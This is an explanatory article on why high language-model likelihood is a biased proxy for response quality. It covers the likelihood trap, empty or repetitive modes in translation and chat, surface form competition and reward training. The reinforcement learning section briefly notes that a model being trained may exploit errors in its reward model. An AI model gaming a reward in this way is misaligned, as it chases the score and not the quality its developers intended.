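# Why high model likelihood is a biased proxy for response quality

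## What is a response's likelihood, and why use it to judge quality?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. A response's likelihood is the probability that the model, writing freely, would produce exactly that response to a given prompt. Researchers and developers rank candidate answers by likelihood, train models to raise it, and report it as a measure of text quality. They expect that a model trained on human writing should give good writing a high probability, and up to a point it does. But likelihood is a biased proxy for quality, because its errors tend to favour familiar, generic or repetitive text.

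### From next tokens to whole responses

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the prompt and everything written so far. The likelihood of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of these:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Developers also use likelihood to train the model. They want it to give the texts in its training corpus a high probability, so they adjust its weights to minimise the negative logarithm of that probability (Wiher, Meister and Cotterell, 2022, *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*).

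An invented model with only a few possible responses keeps the arithmetic simple. When someone asks how a film was, it starts with "Good" (probability 1/2), "Dull" (1/4) or "Slow" (1/4). The first two responses end there. "Slow" is followed by "and" or "but", each with probability 1/2. "Slow and" always continues with "sad", while "Slow but" continues with "good" (1/2), "fine" (1/4), "lovely" (1/8) or "funny" (1/8). Real models also assign a probability to a marker that ends the response. In this example, that probability is 1 wherever a response ends, so leaving the marker out doesn't change any response's likelihood.

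The likelihood of "Slow but lovely" is 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/64, or about 0.016. Its log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of that, −4.16. Practitioners prefer logarithms because multiplying hundreds of small probabilities soon gives a number too small for a computer to store, and adding their logarithms avoids this. Log-likelihoods are never above zero, and closer to zero means more likely. Dividing by the three tokens gives a per-token log-likelihood of −1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the negated per-token log-likelihood, here exactly 4, which means that each token was on average as hard to predict as a pick among four equally likely options.

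| Response | Likelihood | Log-likelihood | Per-token log-likelihood | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 2.00 |
| Dull | 1/4 | −1.39 | −1.39 | 4.00 |
| Slow and sad | 1/8 | −2.08 | −0.69 | 2.00 |
| Slow but good | 1/16 | −2.77 | −0.92 | 2.52 |
| Slow but fine | 1/32 | −3.47 | −1.16 | 3.17 |
| Slow but lovely | 1/64 | −4.16 | −1.39 | 4.00 |
| Slow but funny | 1/64 | −4.16 | −1.39 | 4.00 |

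The two scores rank these responses differently. "Dull" is four times as likely as "Slow but good", but "Slow but good" has the better per-token score. Whole-response likelihood penalizes length, since each extra token multiplies the total by a number no greater than 1. The per-token average removes that penalty, but it also lets a long response dilute the effect of one surprising word with many easy ones. So a claim that "more likely" responses are better, or worse, means little unless the score is specified.

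The mode is the most probable output, here "Good". Entropy is the average negative log-likelihood of all the model's outputs, weighted by how often each occurs. For the seven answers, the entropy is 1.36. "Slow but lovely" has a negative log-likelihood of 4.16, about three times that average.

Nobody can draw up the table for a real model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁹⁴ different twenty-token responses. Instead, people estimate entropy from samples and look for the mode with shortcuts that can miss it, such as greedy search and beam search. Greedy search takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step and extends them all.

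### How developers train and compare responses

A model trained only to predict the next token has learned to continue text rather than to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It produced the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in internet gambling law and an international convention on plant breeders' rights. Developers use further training to turn such a model into an assistant.

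Much of that training starts from preference pairs. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, which leaves a chosen and a rejected response. A reward model then learns to predict such choices. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score r for a response, and the standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

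P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A response that scores two points higher than another has an 88% chance of winning the comparison. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

Reinforcement learning puts the reward model to work. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left to itself this goes wrong, because, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, the model may exploit errors in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model, usually the model's own starting point. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In plain words: take the responses that the trained model now writes, compare how probable each is under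 the trained model and under the reference model, and average the gap between the two log-likelihoods. The gap is zero if the models are identical, and large if the trained model often writes things that the reference model would almost never write. With π for the trained model, π_ref for the reference model and β for the strength of the penalty, training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)].

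Expanding the bracket gives a term +β log π_ref(y | x), which rewards text that is likely under the reference model. Likelihood therefore influences ordinary training even where nobody chose it as a measure of quality. The other term, −β log π(y | x), penalizes text that is likely under the trained model, which encourages that model to keep its outputs varied.

Model judges are a cheaper substitute for human raters. A model judge is a language model that receives instructions on how to judge, a question and two answers, and ends its output with a verdict of A, B or a tie. Lambert notes that such judges tend to do worse than dedicated reward models on tests built for reward models.

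### The case for likelihood

People wrote most of a model's training data, and most of them wrote competently. If the model's probabilities match human text well, then a more probable string should be more human-like, and readers should judge it better, as Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*. A similar argument applies to truth: training data are mostly correct, so correct continuations should be more probable than incorrect ones. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) describes this expectation as seemingly natural but too simple.

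The idea has real support in practice. Unrestricted sampling from a model often produces incoherent text, because thousands of absurd next tokens each have a small probability and one is occasionally chosen. Excluding these tokens makes the output likelier and much better. Wiher and colleagues found that high-probability outputs did well on quality in machine translation but badly in story generation. In open-ended writing, people's ratings rise with likelihood only up to a point and then fall, a pattern known as the likelihood trap.

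A more ambitious version of the argument comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring the reward an expert is pursuing from the expert's actions. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that any model trained on next-token prediction contains a general-purpose reward model, which one can extract from its raw next-token scores. If that holds without qualification, nobody needs to collect preferences. But the proof assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations by experts, and much of the internet text used for training does not meet that standard.

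Convenience probably explains more of likelihood's popularity than the theory does. Scoring an existing response takes one pass through the network and generates no new text. Every response gets a score, because the function that produces next-token probabilities never outputs an exact zero. Likelihood can therefore score mathematics, code or a letter of condolence, whereas automatic checkers exist for the first two but not the third, and taking a majority vote over several attempts requires short answers that can be counted. Likelihood also gives a separate figure for each token.

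Likelihood also needs no labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) illustrates this with the template "Albert Einstein won [award] in [year] for [contribution]". The sum of the probabilities that a model gives to the words filling the blanks roughly measures how well the claim fits what the model learned in training. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to whole datasets. Its method searches for the set of labels in which each label is as predictable as possible from all the others, and also checks that the labels don't contradict one another.

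*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for plain likelihood as a training reward. Gorbett and Shirazi trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on open-ended prompts, without using the human-preference data that came with them. The reward was the log-likelihood of each response under a separate, more capable model. Two model judges compared the results on 805 test prompts. The trained models beat their starting points every time, with win rates from 52.5% to 71.4%, counting a tie as half a win.

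That is a real gain from a signal that is easy to obtain, but some of it has little to do with likelihood. When Gorbett and Shirazi replaced the scoring model with an untrained network of random weights, the model trained on its scores still won 55.8% of comparisons against the model before training. With the best real scoring models, the win rate was 70.0%. The judges were language models, not people, and Gorbett and Shirazi concede that their reward measures how unsurprising a response is, not whether it is correct. They did not test long training runs, where they expect any collapse towards the text that the scoring model rates most likely to appear.

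### Five signals that are easy to confuse

The literature uses "likelihood", "probability" and "confidence" loosely for at least five different quantities, and a result about one often does not hold for another.

Gorbett and Shirazi used the likelihood of the response itself, as defined above. It measures how predictable the exact wording is to a particular model, which may be the model that wrote the response or a different one. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026), for instance, uses a specialist scoring model fine-tuned on high-quality text from the relevant domain. Because the score depends on wording, two paraphrases with the same meaning can get very different values.

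A model's confidence while writing is a property of the whole next-token distribution at each step, regardless of which token is chosen. Two measures of it are entropy and self-certainty, which is how far the distribution is from uniform. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) lists both among the rewards that don't require knowing the correct answer. Suppose one token has probability 0.99 and another 0.01, and the response contains the second. The model was very confident at that step (the entropy is 0.06), but the token was very unlikely (its negative log-probability is 4.6). Confidence and likelihood are easy to confuse because, when a model samples from its own distribution, the expected negative log-probability of the next token equals the entropy.

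Computing the likelihood of a known good answer requires someone to supply that answer. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) have a model write out its reasoning z for a prompt p, and then compute log π(a* | p, z), where a* is the reference answer from the dataset. This measures how likely the model is to give the reference answer after that reasoning. The model doesn't need to write its own answer, and the probability of the reasoning itself doesn't count toward the score.

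The exact formula matters a lot. The raw probability of a* is the chance of reproducing the reference answer word for word, which is close to zero for long answers. A hundred tokens with probability 0.9 each give a product of about 0.00003, while its logarithm is a more manageable −10.5. *RLPR* (2025) instead averages the token probabilities, on the grounds that a product changes too much over small differences such as a synonym.

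To score a response with a verdict token, one puts the response in the prompt, asks the model whether it is good, and reads off the probability of "Yes". One can also show the model two responses and read off the probabilities of "A" and "B". Both methods measure how strongly the model predicts a verdict. The score doesn't include the probability of the response's own words, though predictable wording may still sway the verdict. Multiple-choice tests involve a similar choice. Lambert points out that an evaluator can score either the letter of an option or its full text, and that predicting the letter is much simpler. Scoring the full text also brings back the likelihood of the wording, which favors familiar phrases.

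Finally, there is the ratio of two models' likelihoods, usually a trained model's against its reference model's:

β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The log ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model measures how much training has raised or lowered that probability. A stock phrase that is common under both models scores about zero. A response that has gone from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores well, though the trained model will still hardly ever write it. Developers can train this ratio on preference pairs, as they would an ordinary reward model, to get an "implicit" reward model.

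In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show how far such a ratio can diverge from likelihood. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The training data were pairs of valid and invalid routes. On new networks, the likelihood ratio ranked the valid route above the invalid one 99.3% of the time, slightly better than an ordinary reward model's 98.0%. The same model produced no valid routes when asked to generate them.

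## How does human-rated quality change as likelihood rises?

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) named the likelihood trap in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* and were the first to measure how ratings rise and then fall across the whole range of likelihoods. Earlier researchers had mostly looked at the two ends of that range.

### The 2020 rating curve

Average human ratings of text written by GPT-2 rose with log-likelihood up to −58.09 (about −1.94 per token, or a perplexity of 7), then fell. The researchers used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They gave it the first twenty words of a web article and had it write exactly 30 more tokens, so length could not affect the comparison. They chose 100 continuations spread over a wide range of log-likelihoods, and 146 crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale from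 "Terrible" to "High Quality".

One prompt is a complaint about a phone menu that someone has changed to push callers towards email. It breaks off at "you can still get a live", and GPT-2 continued it in these ways:

| Log-likelihood | Per token | How the continuation goes | The researchers' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −229 | −7.63 | "answer from a female administratoria", then strings of random letters | Nonsense |
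| −86 | −2.87 | "message or call on line, so I suppose they are just using that…" | Reasonable |
| −23 | −0.77 | "link to a phone number here", then the prompt again, word for word | Repetition |

GPT-2 gives the repetitive continuation about 10²⁷ times the probability of the reasonable one.

The decimals in −58.09 shouldn't be taken as precise. Each point on the curve averages five continuations, so there are only about twenty points. The raters had passed a qualifying test that three in four applicants failed, but when several of them compared the same continuations, their agreement was only about 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The turning point also depends on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues estimate that under 0.5% of GPT-2's samples lie beyond it, but for some prompts a cutoff at the same value would discard nearly half of the samples.

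More data supports the rising part of the curve. In a larger experiment, crowdworkers rated nearly 10,000 continuations that GPT-2 generated under twenty sampling settings. Unrestricted sampling produced the most varied text, which got the worst ratings by a wide margin. Ratings improved as the settings favoured likely tokens more strongly.

Even so, likelihood leaves much of quality unexplained. The researchers also paired continuations that had the same total log-likelihood but came from different sampling methods. Raters clearly preferred those sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which shifts probability towards the likelier tokens at every step, to those from unrestricted sampling. One possible reason is that the total doesn't show how surprise is spread across the tokens. A log-likelihood of −60 can come from thirty tokens at −2 each, which may read smoothly, or from twenty-eight tokens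 at −1 and two absurd ones at −16.

### How likely is human writing?

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had already found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that good human writing isn't near the top of the likelihood range, where it should be if the likeliest text were the best. They had the same size of GPT-2 continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens, producing 5,000 passages, and compared these with what people had written.

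Their methods included greedy search, beam search and restricted kinds of sampling. Top-40 sampling draws each token from the 40 most likely. Nucleus sampling, which they invented, draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, here 95%. They counted a passage as stuck in a loop if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Log-likelihood of 30 tokens at that rate | Passages ending in a loop |
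|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted sampling | 22.73 | −94 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | −77 | 0.36% |
| Human writers | 12.38 | −75 | 0.28% |
| Top-40 sampling | 6.88 | −58 | 0.78% |
| Top-40 sampling, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | −37 | 8.86% |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | −12 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | −12 | 28.94% |

The third column converts the perplexities to the scale of the 2020 rating curve. The conversion is rough because the prompts differ and long passages tend to get more predictable as they go on, but the two studies agree well. Human writing is at about −75, which is less likely than the curve's turn at −58. Loops are rare until around that turn, then become common as likelihood rises further.

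The generated text is bad, which is consistent with the numbers. Given a news item about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, beam search produced half a sentence about a study from the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México and then repeated the university's name over and over. Unrestricted sampling described the unicorns as cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros".

More training data did not eliminate the repetition, at least at the scale of the time. *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (See, Pappu and colleagues, 2019) compared the smallest GPT-2 with an older story-writing model trained on one forty-fifth as much data. When both models sampled only from the few most likely tokens, they repeated themselves about equally. When both sampled freely, their repetition rates came close to that of human stories. The study counted repetition automatically, without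 human raters.

Holtzman and colleagues suspect that human text will never be the most probable text, however good the model. People avoid stating the obvious, so they have little reason to write a passage in which every word is expected. In their data, human writing seldom stayed predictable for many tokens before using a less likely word that told the reader something.

### Does good text carry an average amount of information?

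*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a testable hypothesis. In information theory, the information in a text is its negative log-likelihood, so entropy is the average amount of information. The paper's "expected information hypothesis" is that text seems human when its information is close to the entropy. Text with much less information is boring, and text with much more is hard to follow. The hypothesis is based on the typical set, the group of outputs with near-average log-probability.

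They tested it on stories from a version of GPT-2 and on news summaries from BART, another model of that period. The test went as follows:

1. For each story prompt or article, they drew 100 unrestricted samples from the model and used them to estimate the entropy and the standard deviation of the information.
2. They generated one text with each of several methods, from greedy search to unrestricted sampling, and added the text that a person had written for the same input.
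3. Five people rated each text from 0 to 7 on two criteria. For stories these were fluency and naturalness, and for summaries quality and accuracy.
4. They took the human text and the three top-rated texts for each input, and counted how many fell within one standard deviation of the entropy. They compared that share with the share of unrestricted samples in the same band.

The good texts fell inside the band more often than the samples did, and the difference was statistically significant. Texts inside the band also had higher average ratings than texts outside it. The worst-rated texts tended to carry too little information, which means they were too likely. When Meister and colleagues plotted story ratings against information per token, they found a turning point like the one in the 2020 curve.

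This is good evidence that very likely text is worse, but only weak evidence for the hypothesis's other claim, that too much information is also bad. Nearly all the generation methods favour likely tokens, so fewer than 5% of the rated texts were less likely than the band.

Being close to the entropy is also not enough to make a text good. The information in unrestricted samples averages to the entropy by definition, yet the raters in 2020 liked those samples least. In the invented film example, "Dull" is the answer whose information is closest to the entropy.

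### Very likely text still rates badly

These studies used GPT-2 and BART, which are small and old by the standards of 2026, but their finding about the most likely text has held up. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports human ratings on a five-point scale for text from several generation methods. Beam search got the lowest average, 2.00. Contrastive search, which picks among the likeliest tokens but penalizes repetition, got 2.30, and human text got 3.26. Penalizing repetition therefore closed only a small part of the gap between beam search and human text.

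In the same study, the correlation between ratings and "estimated probability" was just 0.097, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 300. This probability is a detector's estimate of the chance that a machine wrote the passage, based on how predictable the passage is and how varied its wording is, not the likelihood of the text. The detector gave 1.00 to a passage stuck in a loop and 0.88 to one that was scrambled nonsense. Its score doesn't separate the two ends of the likelihood range, so the correlation can't show whether ratings rise or fall with likelihood.

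Garcés Arias and colleagues checked where five open models ranked each token in human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles. The writer's token typically ranked first or second, but the average rank was between 50 and 155 because a few tokens were very far down the list. About 18% of human tokens were outside the top ten.

These unlikely choices are mostly content words, such as nouns and verbs. In a separate check with GPT-2, 42% of the tokens in content words fell outside the model's ten most likely predictions, compared with 12% for words like "the" and "of". This fits the older view of human text as mostly predictable words with an occasional informative one. A method that always picks the most likely token will miss the informative words.

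### Where the turn lies, and whether there is one

The evidence is much less clear away from the extreme. The largest recent test, *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026), used short stories from *The New Yorker* and from Tell-Me-A-Story, a collection that skilled writers produced in workshops. At each point in a story, one of 28 models wrote the next sentence, using the same number of tokens as the author's sentence. The model then scored both sentences.

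By this measure the professionals' sentences were far less predictable, with a negative log-likelihood two to four times that of the models' own sentences. But a model assigns high likelihood to its own samples, which inflates the ratio. When Sui had an independent model score the sentences from four of the 28, the ratio fell to between 1.02 and 1.16, though the professionals' sentences were still less predictable in every comparison.

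Sui then asked whether the more surprising passages were also better, and added a third collection, Ghostbuster, of essays, news and creative writing. The quality scores came from a model trained on experts' choices between pairs of creative passages. No person rated these texts, and Sui agrees that human judgments should supplement the scores.

For human-written text, 22 of the 64 combinations of model and dataset (34%) showed an inverted U, in which quality rises with surprise and then falls. That sounds like partial support for the likelihood trap everywhere. Splitting the result by dataset gives a different impression:

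| Dataset | Models tested | Quality as human text gets more surprising |
|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 28 | No significant relationship for any model |
| Tell-Me-A-Story | 28 | Rises, then falls for 22 models; rises ever more slowly for 6 |
| Ghostbuster | 8 | Rises steadily for all 8 models |

The shape depends almost entirely on which texts Sui used, and hardly at all on which model scored them. That makes sense, because models largely agree about which texts are predictable. Garcés Arias and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.88 between the rankings of four different models. So the 64 combinations are closer to three independent experiments than to 64, and one of the three showed an inverted U.

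Even there the curve is gentle. The peak is about two standard deviations above the average surprise, so only a small share of passages lie beyond it, and a curved fit explains less than an additional 1% of the variance compared with a straight line. Across all the combinations, the average correlation between surprise and quality was 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for model text. The sign is fairly consistent, but likelihood explains almost none of the variation in quality.

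Other recent studies disagree on whether ratings rise or fall with likelihood. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) reports that the odds of people judging an expression creative nearly double with each standard deviation increase in log perplexity, although the great majority of highly novel expressions were not judged creative. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a slight tendency for people to prefer texts with lower perplexity. The first study concerns single expressions and the second whole texts, which may explain some of the difference, since a reader can enjoy one striking phrase but not a page of them.

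In scientific writing, human ratings fall very slightly as likelihood rises. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) covers 8,005 conference papers and reports a correlation of about 0.03 between reviewers' ratings and perplexity, which falls as likelihood rises. The effect was clearer at the top, where high-perplexity papers were more likely to receive extremely positive ratings and to win awards.

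For models trained on preferences, there is a theoretical reason to expect quality to fall as likelihood rises. The penalised training objective has an exact solution, in which the trained model's probabilities π are related to the reference model's probabilities π_ref and the reward r by

log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y)/β = log π(y | x) + log Z(x),

where Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Most text sampled from the trained model has a log π close to the average. For a given prompt the right-hand side therefore hardly varies between large batches of samples, and a batch with a higher average reward must have a lower average likelihood under the reference model.

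Tan and colleagues prove that transformers, the usual design for language models, show such a trade-off between likelihood and reward with a probability that approaches one exponentially fast as the batch grows. They suggest raising the temperature to get less likely text with a higher reward, but human raters in 2020 scored GPT-2's text lower as the temperature rose. The proof covers a reward model's scores, not human ratings, and it applies to batches of text. A single string of random letters, for example, is very unlikely but earns no reward.

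The 2020 and 2026 findings probably conflict less than they seem to. The least likely of GPT-2's unrestricted samples included plenty of gibberish, which alone would make ratings rise with likelihood. Professional stories contain no gibberish, so low likelihood rarely marks bad writing in them, and raters weakly prefer less predictable text.

The relationship between likelihood and quality similarly depends on the task. In translation, the source text determines the content, so an unlikely wording is more often a mistake than a good choice. That would explain the difference between translation and stories that Wiher and colleagues found.

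## Why is the most probable text so often bad?

A language model's most probable output is often empty, repetitive or bland, and no single cause explains all three. Some causes are errors in training, but others would affect even a perfect model.

### The mode is atypical

Suppose a model writes 100 tokens independently, each time choosing a common token with probability 0.9 and a rare one with probability 0.1. The most probable text has no rare tokens. Its probability is 0.9¹⁰⁰, about 1 in 38,000, and its log-likelihood is −10.5. Samples from the model usually have about ten rare tokens, and the log-likelihood of a text with exactly ten is 90 × log 0.9 + 10 × log 0.1, or −32.5.

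Any particular text with ten rare tokens is about 3.5 billion times less likely than the mode, but there are 17 trillion such texts, so a sample is far more likely to be one of them than to be the mode. About 94% of samples have between five and fifteen rare tokens, and these texts make up the typical set. Their log-likelihoods are near −32.5, the average for the whole distribution. The mode's log-likelihood is more than three standard deviations above that average.

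Real models also spread their probability thinly. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, trained models to translate between English and three other languages (German, Sinhala and Nepali), then drew 1,000 sample translations for each sentence. On sentences similar to the training data, those samples covered between 16% and 58% of the total probability on average, depending on the languages. On Sinhala and Nepali test sentences from other kinds of text, they covered less than 1% and included the beam search translation less than 9% of the time.

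Atypical text can still be good, though. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023), where "MAP" means choosing the mode, describes good 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. The arithmetic is the same as above, but the typical story has ten mistakes and the mode has none. So avoiding unlikely tokens helps when they are mistakes but hurts when they carry the information, as they often do in human writing.

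### Every extra token costs probability

Whole-response likelihood favors short outputs. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, measured how strongly by finding the true mode, the translation the model rates most probable. Their search builds translations one token at a time and abandons a partial translation once its log-likelihood falls below that of the best complete translation so far. This never discards the mode, because further tokens can only lower the total.

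The experiment used 2,169 English sentences and a model that translates them into German. For 51.8% of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. This was true of almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens. On BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, beam search got 30.3, while exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, got 2.1. Beam search is also meant to find the most probable translation, and it did well partly because it missed it for 57.7% of sentences.

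The model also gave high probability to translations that were too short but not empty. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the most probable translations were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source. Other architectures had the same problem, and even with their strongest system, the most probable translation was empty for 25.8% of sentences.

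*Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) reports a German-to-English model that gave correct translations a log-probability of about −0.40 per token and the empty translation a total of −8.94, or about 1 in 7,600. At that rate, a correct translation of 20 tokens has a log-probability of about −8.0 and is more probable than the empty one, but a correct translation of 23 tokens has about −9.2 and is less probable.

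Label smoothing, a common training technique, makes this worse. It discourages overconfidence by training the model to leave some probability, here a tenth, for incorrect tokens. With it, correct translations got a log probability of −0.51 per token, or −10.2 for 20 tokens. The empty translation got −9.41, which makes it more probable than even a 20-token correct translation.

The empty translation gets even this much probability even though Shi and colleagues had removed every empty sentence from the training data. They traced the problem to the end marker, which is the same for every training translation. The model learns that this marker is a common token, so it gives the marker some probability even at the start of a translation. When they used a different end marker for each length, the log-probability of stopping immediately fell from −9.41 to −30.7, and the share of test sentences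 with an empty translation fell from 52.5% to 2.5%.

### A little bad data is enough

Bad training data can produce the same result even if the model makes no errors. Suppose 1% of the training translations of a sentence are empty, and 1,000 good translations share the other 99% equally. Each good translation then has a probability of 0.099%, about a tenth that of the empty one. A perfect model would reproduce these probabilities, so its most probable output would be empty even though 99% of its samples would be good.

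The more good answers there are, the less bad data it takes to make a bad output the most probable one. Yoshida and colleagues calculate the threshold when the bad data consist of ten fixed outputs. If a short sentence has 20 equally good translations, a bad output becomes the most probable only when more than a third of the examples are bad. A scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, which lowers the threshold to a fraction of 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰.

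They also extended exact search to models of seven billion parameters, using 1,000 instructions for each of the three LLaMA-based models.

| Model | Task | Inputs with an empty mode |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | Chinese-to-English translation | 57.7% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned on short stories | Story completion | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B, without fine-tuning | Following instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca, LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on instructions | Following instructions | 16% |
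| Guanaco, LLaMA-7B fine-tuned for chat | Following instructions | 7.7% |

The explanation also fits the exceptions. When LLaMA's mode wasn't empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with a single answer, so the probability was divided among few good answers. The larger models also had other kinds of bad mode. LLaMA's mode often repeated the prompt, and for 46 of the 1,000 instructions Alpaca's mode was a placeholder tag for "no output", which probably came from its fine-tuning data.

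Long inputs are worst affected because the number of good outputs grows roughly exponentially with length. The probability of an empty output would have to shrink just as fast to stay below the probabilities of individual good outputs. *Making the Most of your Model*, a 2024 thesis, reports that in the MarianMT model it falls only from about 10 in 100,000 to 9 in 100,000 as sentences get longer.

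If a few bad outputs are hiding many good ones, excluding the bad ones should reveal good text. Yoshida and colleagues tested this by searching for the most probable output of a fixed length. In one example, a model translated a Chinese headline about a bombing that killed four people in a Thai tourist area. With no length set, the most probable translation was empty, with a log-likelihood of −7.91. At four tokens, the most probable was "Four people died", and at eight it also named the country. The best 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", was good even though its log-likelihood of −9.60 made it only about a fifth as likely as the empty one. When the set length was long enough, nearly all the most probable outputs were fluent and relevant, both in translation and in story completion. This is good evidence against the idea that high-likelihood text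 is generally bad.

The remedy has limits. Exact search at a fixed length was too slow beyond 12 tokens, so Yoshida and colleagues used an approximate search for longer translations. They also took the target length from a human translation, which a working system wouldn't have. Fixing the length also doesn't stop a model from copying its prompt, so for LLaMA they instead guided beam search with a classifier trained on a reward model's scores. Human raters preferred the guided outputs 55.0% of the time and ordinary beam search outputs 30.5% of the time. But the reward model gives higher scores to good answers in general, so some of that gain probably didn't come from removing bad modes.

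### One meaning has many wordings

Suppose a model gives ten wordings of the right answer a probability of 6% each, and one wrong answer 20%. Sampling from the model would produce the right answer 60% of the time. But the single most probable string is the wrong answer, which is more than three times as likely as any one wording of the right answer.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. A "surface form" is a particular wording, and the wordings of one idea compete because probabilities must add up to one. Their example is a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a model puts much of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't an option, so "puddle" may score higher than the right answer. GPT-3 makes a similar mistake about the most populous nation in North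 America. It gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but ranks "U.S. of A." below both.

To test the idea, Holtzman and colleagues used questions that ask for the more plausible of two causes or effects. Normally the model scores two different endings to the same sentence. They swapped the order, putting each option first and having the model score the same ending after it. In one question about why a bar closed, "it was 3 AM" was about 50 times as likely an ending as "it was 3:30AM", though both are good explanations. After the swap, the shared ending scored almost the same with either explanation.

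The evidence is weaker across the whole test. Swapping the order raised the accuracy of plain likelihood for four of the eight model sizes, made no difference for one and lowered it for three, including the largest. The swapped sentences also read less naturally, which may have hidden some of the benefit. Holtzman and colleagues got larger and more consistent gains from a mutual-information score, but that score also corrects for how common a phrase is, so those gains don't isolate the effect of competing wordings.

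In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) showed how to calculate an upper bound on the number of predictions that competition between wordings could change. If a model gives "whirlpool bath" 55% of the probability and "puddle" 35%, the other 10% can't change the winner, even if all of it belongs to synonyms of "puddle". Wiegreffe and colleagues applied this test to six models. When the prompt listed the options and included two worked examples, competing wordings could have affected at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' predictions.

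So this is now a minor problem for multiple-choice tests that list the options, but it remains a serious one for free-form answers, where nobody can list all the acceptable wordings in advance. Longer, more detailed answers also tend to have more possible wordings, so ranking by likelihood favours answers with only a few.

### Some replies fit almost any prompt

"I don't know" is an acceptable reply to many questions. Suppose people give it 10% of the time and otherwise give a reply specific to the question. A model that can distinguish the questions assigns the specific reply a probability of 90%. If a model can't distinguish twenty of the questions from one another, it has to split the 90% among twenty specific replies. Each gets 4.5%, while "I don't know" keeps its 10% and becomes the most probable reply.

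*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If a model can't distinguish n contexts that each call for a different response, and one option fits every context with probability p, then training gives that option probability p and each specific response (1 − p)/n. These are the best probabilities the model could assign, given what it can't distinguish.

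Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020, *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*) measured the effect in chatbots trained on about 80,000 turns of everyday English dialogue. For each training prompt, they compared the model's score for the real reply with its score for "I don't know." Their baseline model scored "I don't know" higher for 71.5% of the prompts, even though it had been trained on the real replies. They used per-token scores, so the shortness of "I don't know" can't be the main reason.

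According to Khayrallah and Sedoc, Csáky and colleagues had earlier attributed the problem to the training data, because a reply that follows many different prompts becomes the standard one. Removing such exchanges from the data reduced the figure only to 62.1%, while choosing better training settings reduced it to 4.7%. Most of the problem in this case was therefore a poorly fitted model, as the calculation with twenty questions would suggest. But fixing the ranking raised raters' average score for how interesting the chatbot's replies were only from 2.6 to 2.7 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.0 for human replies.

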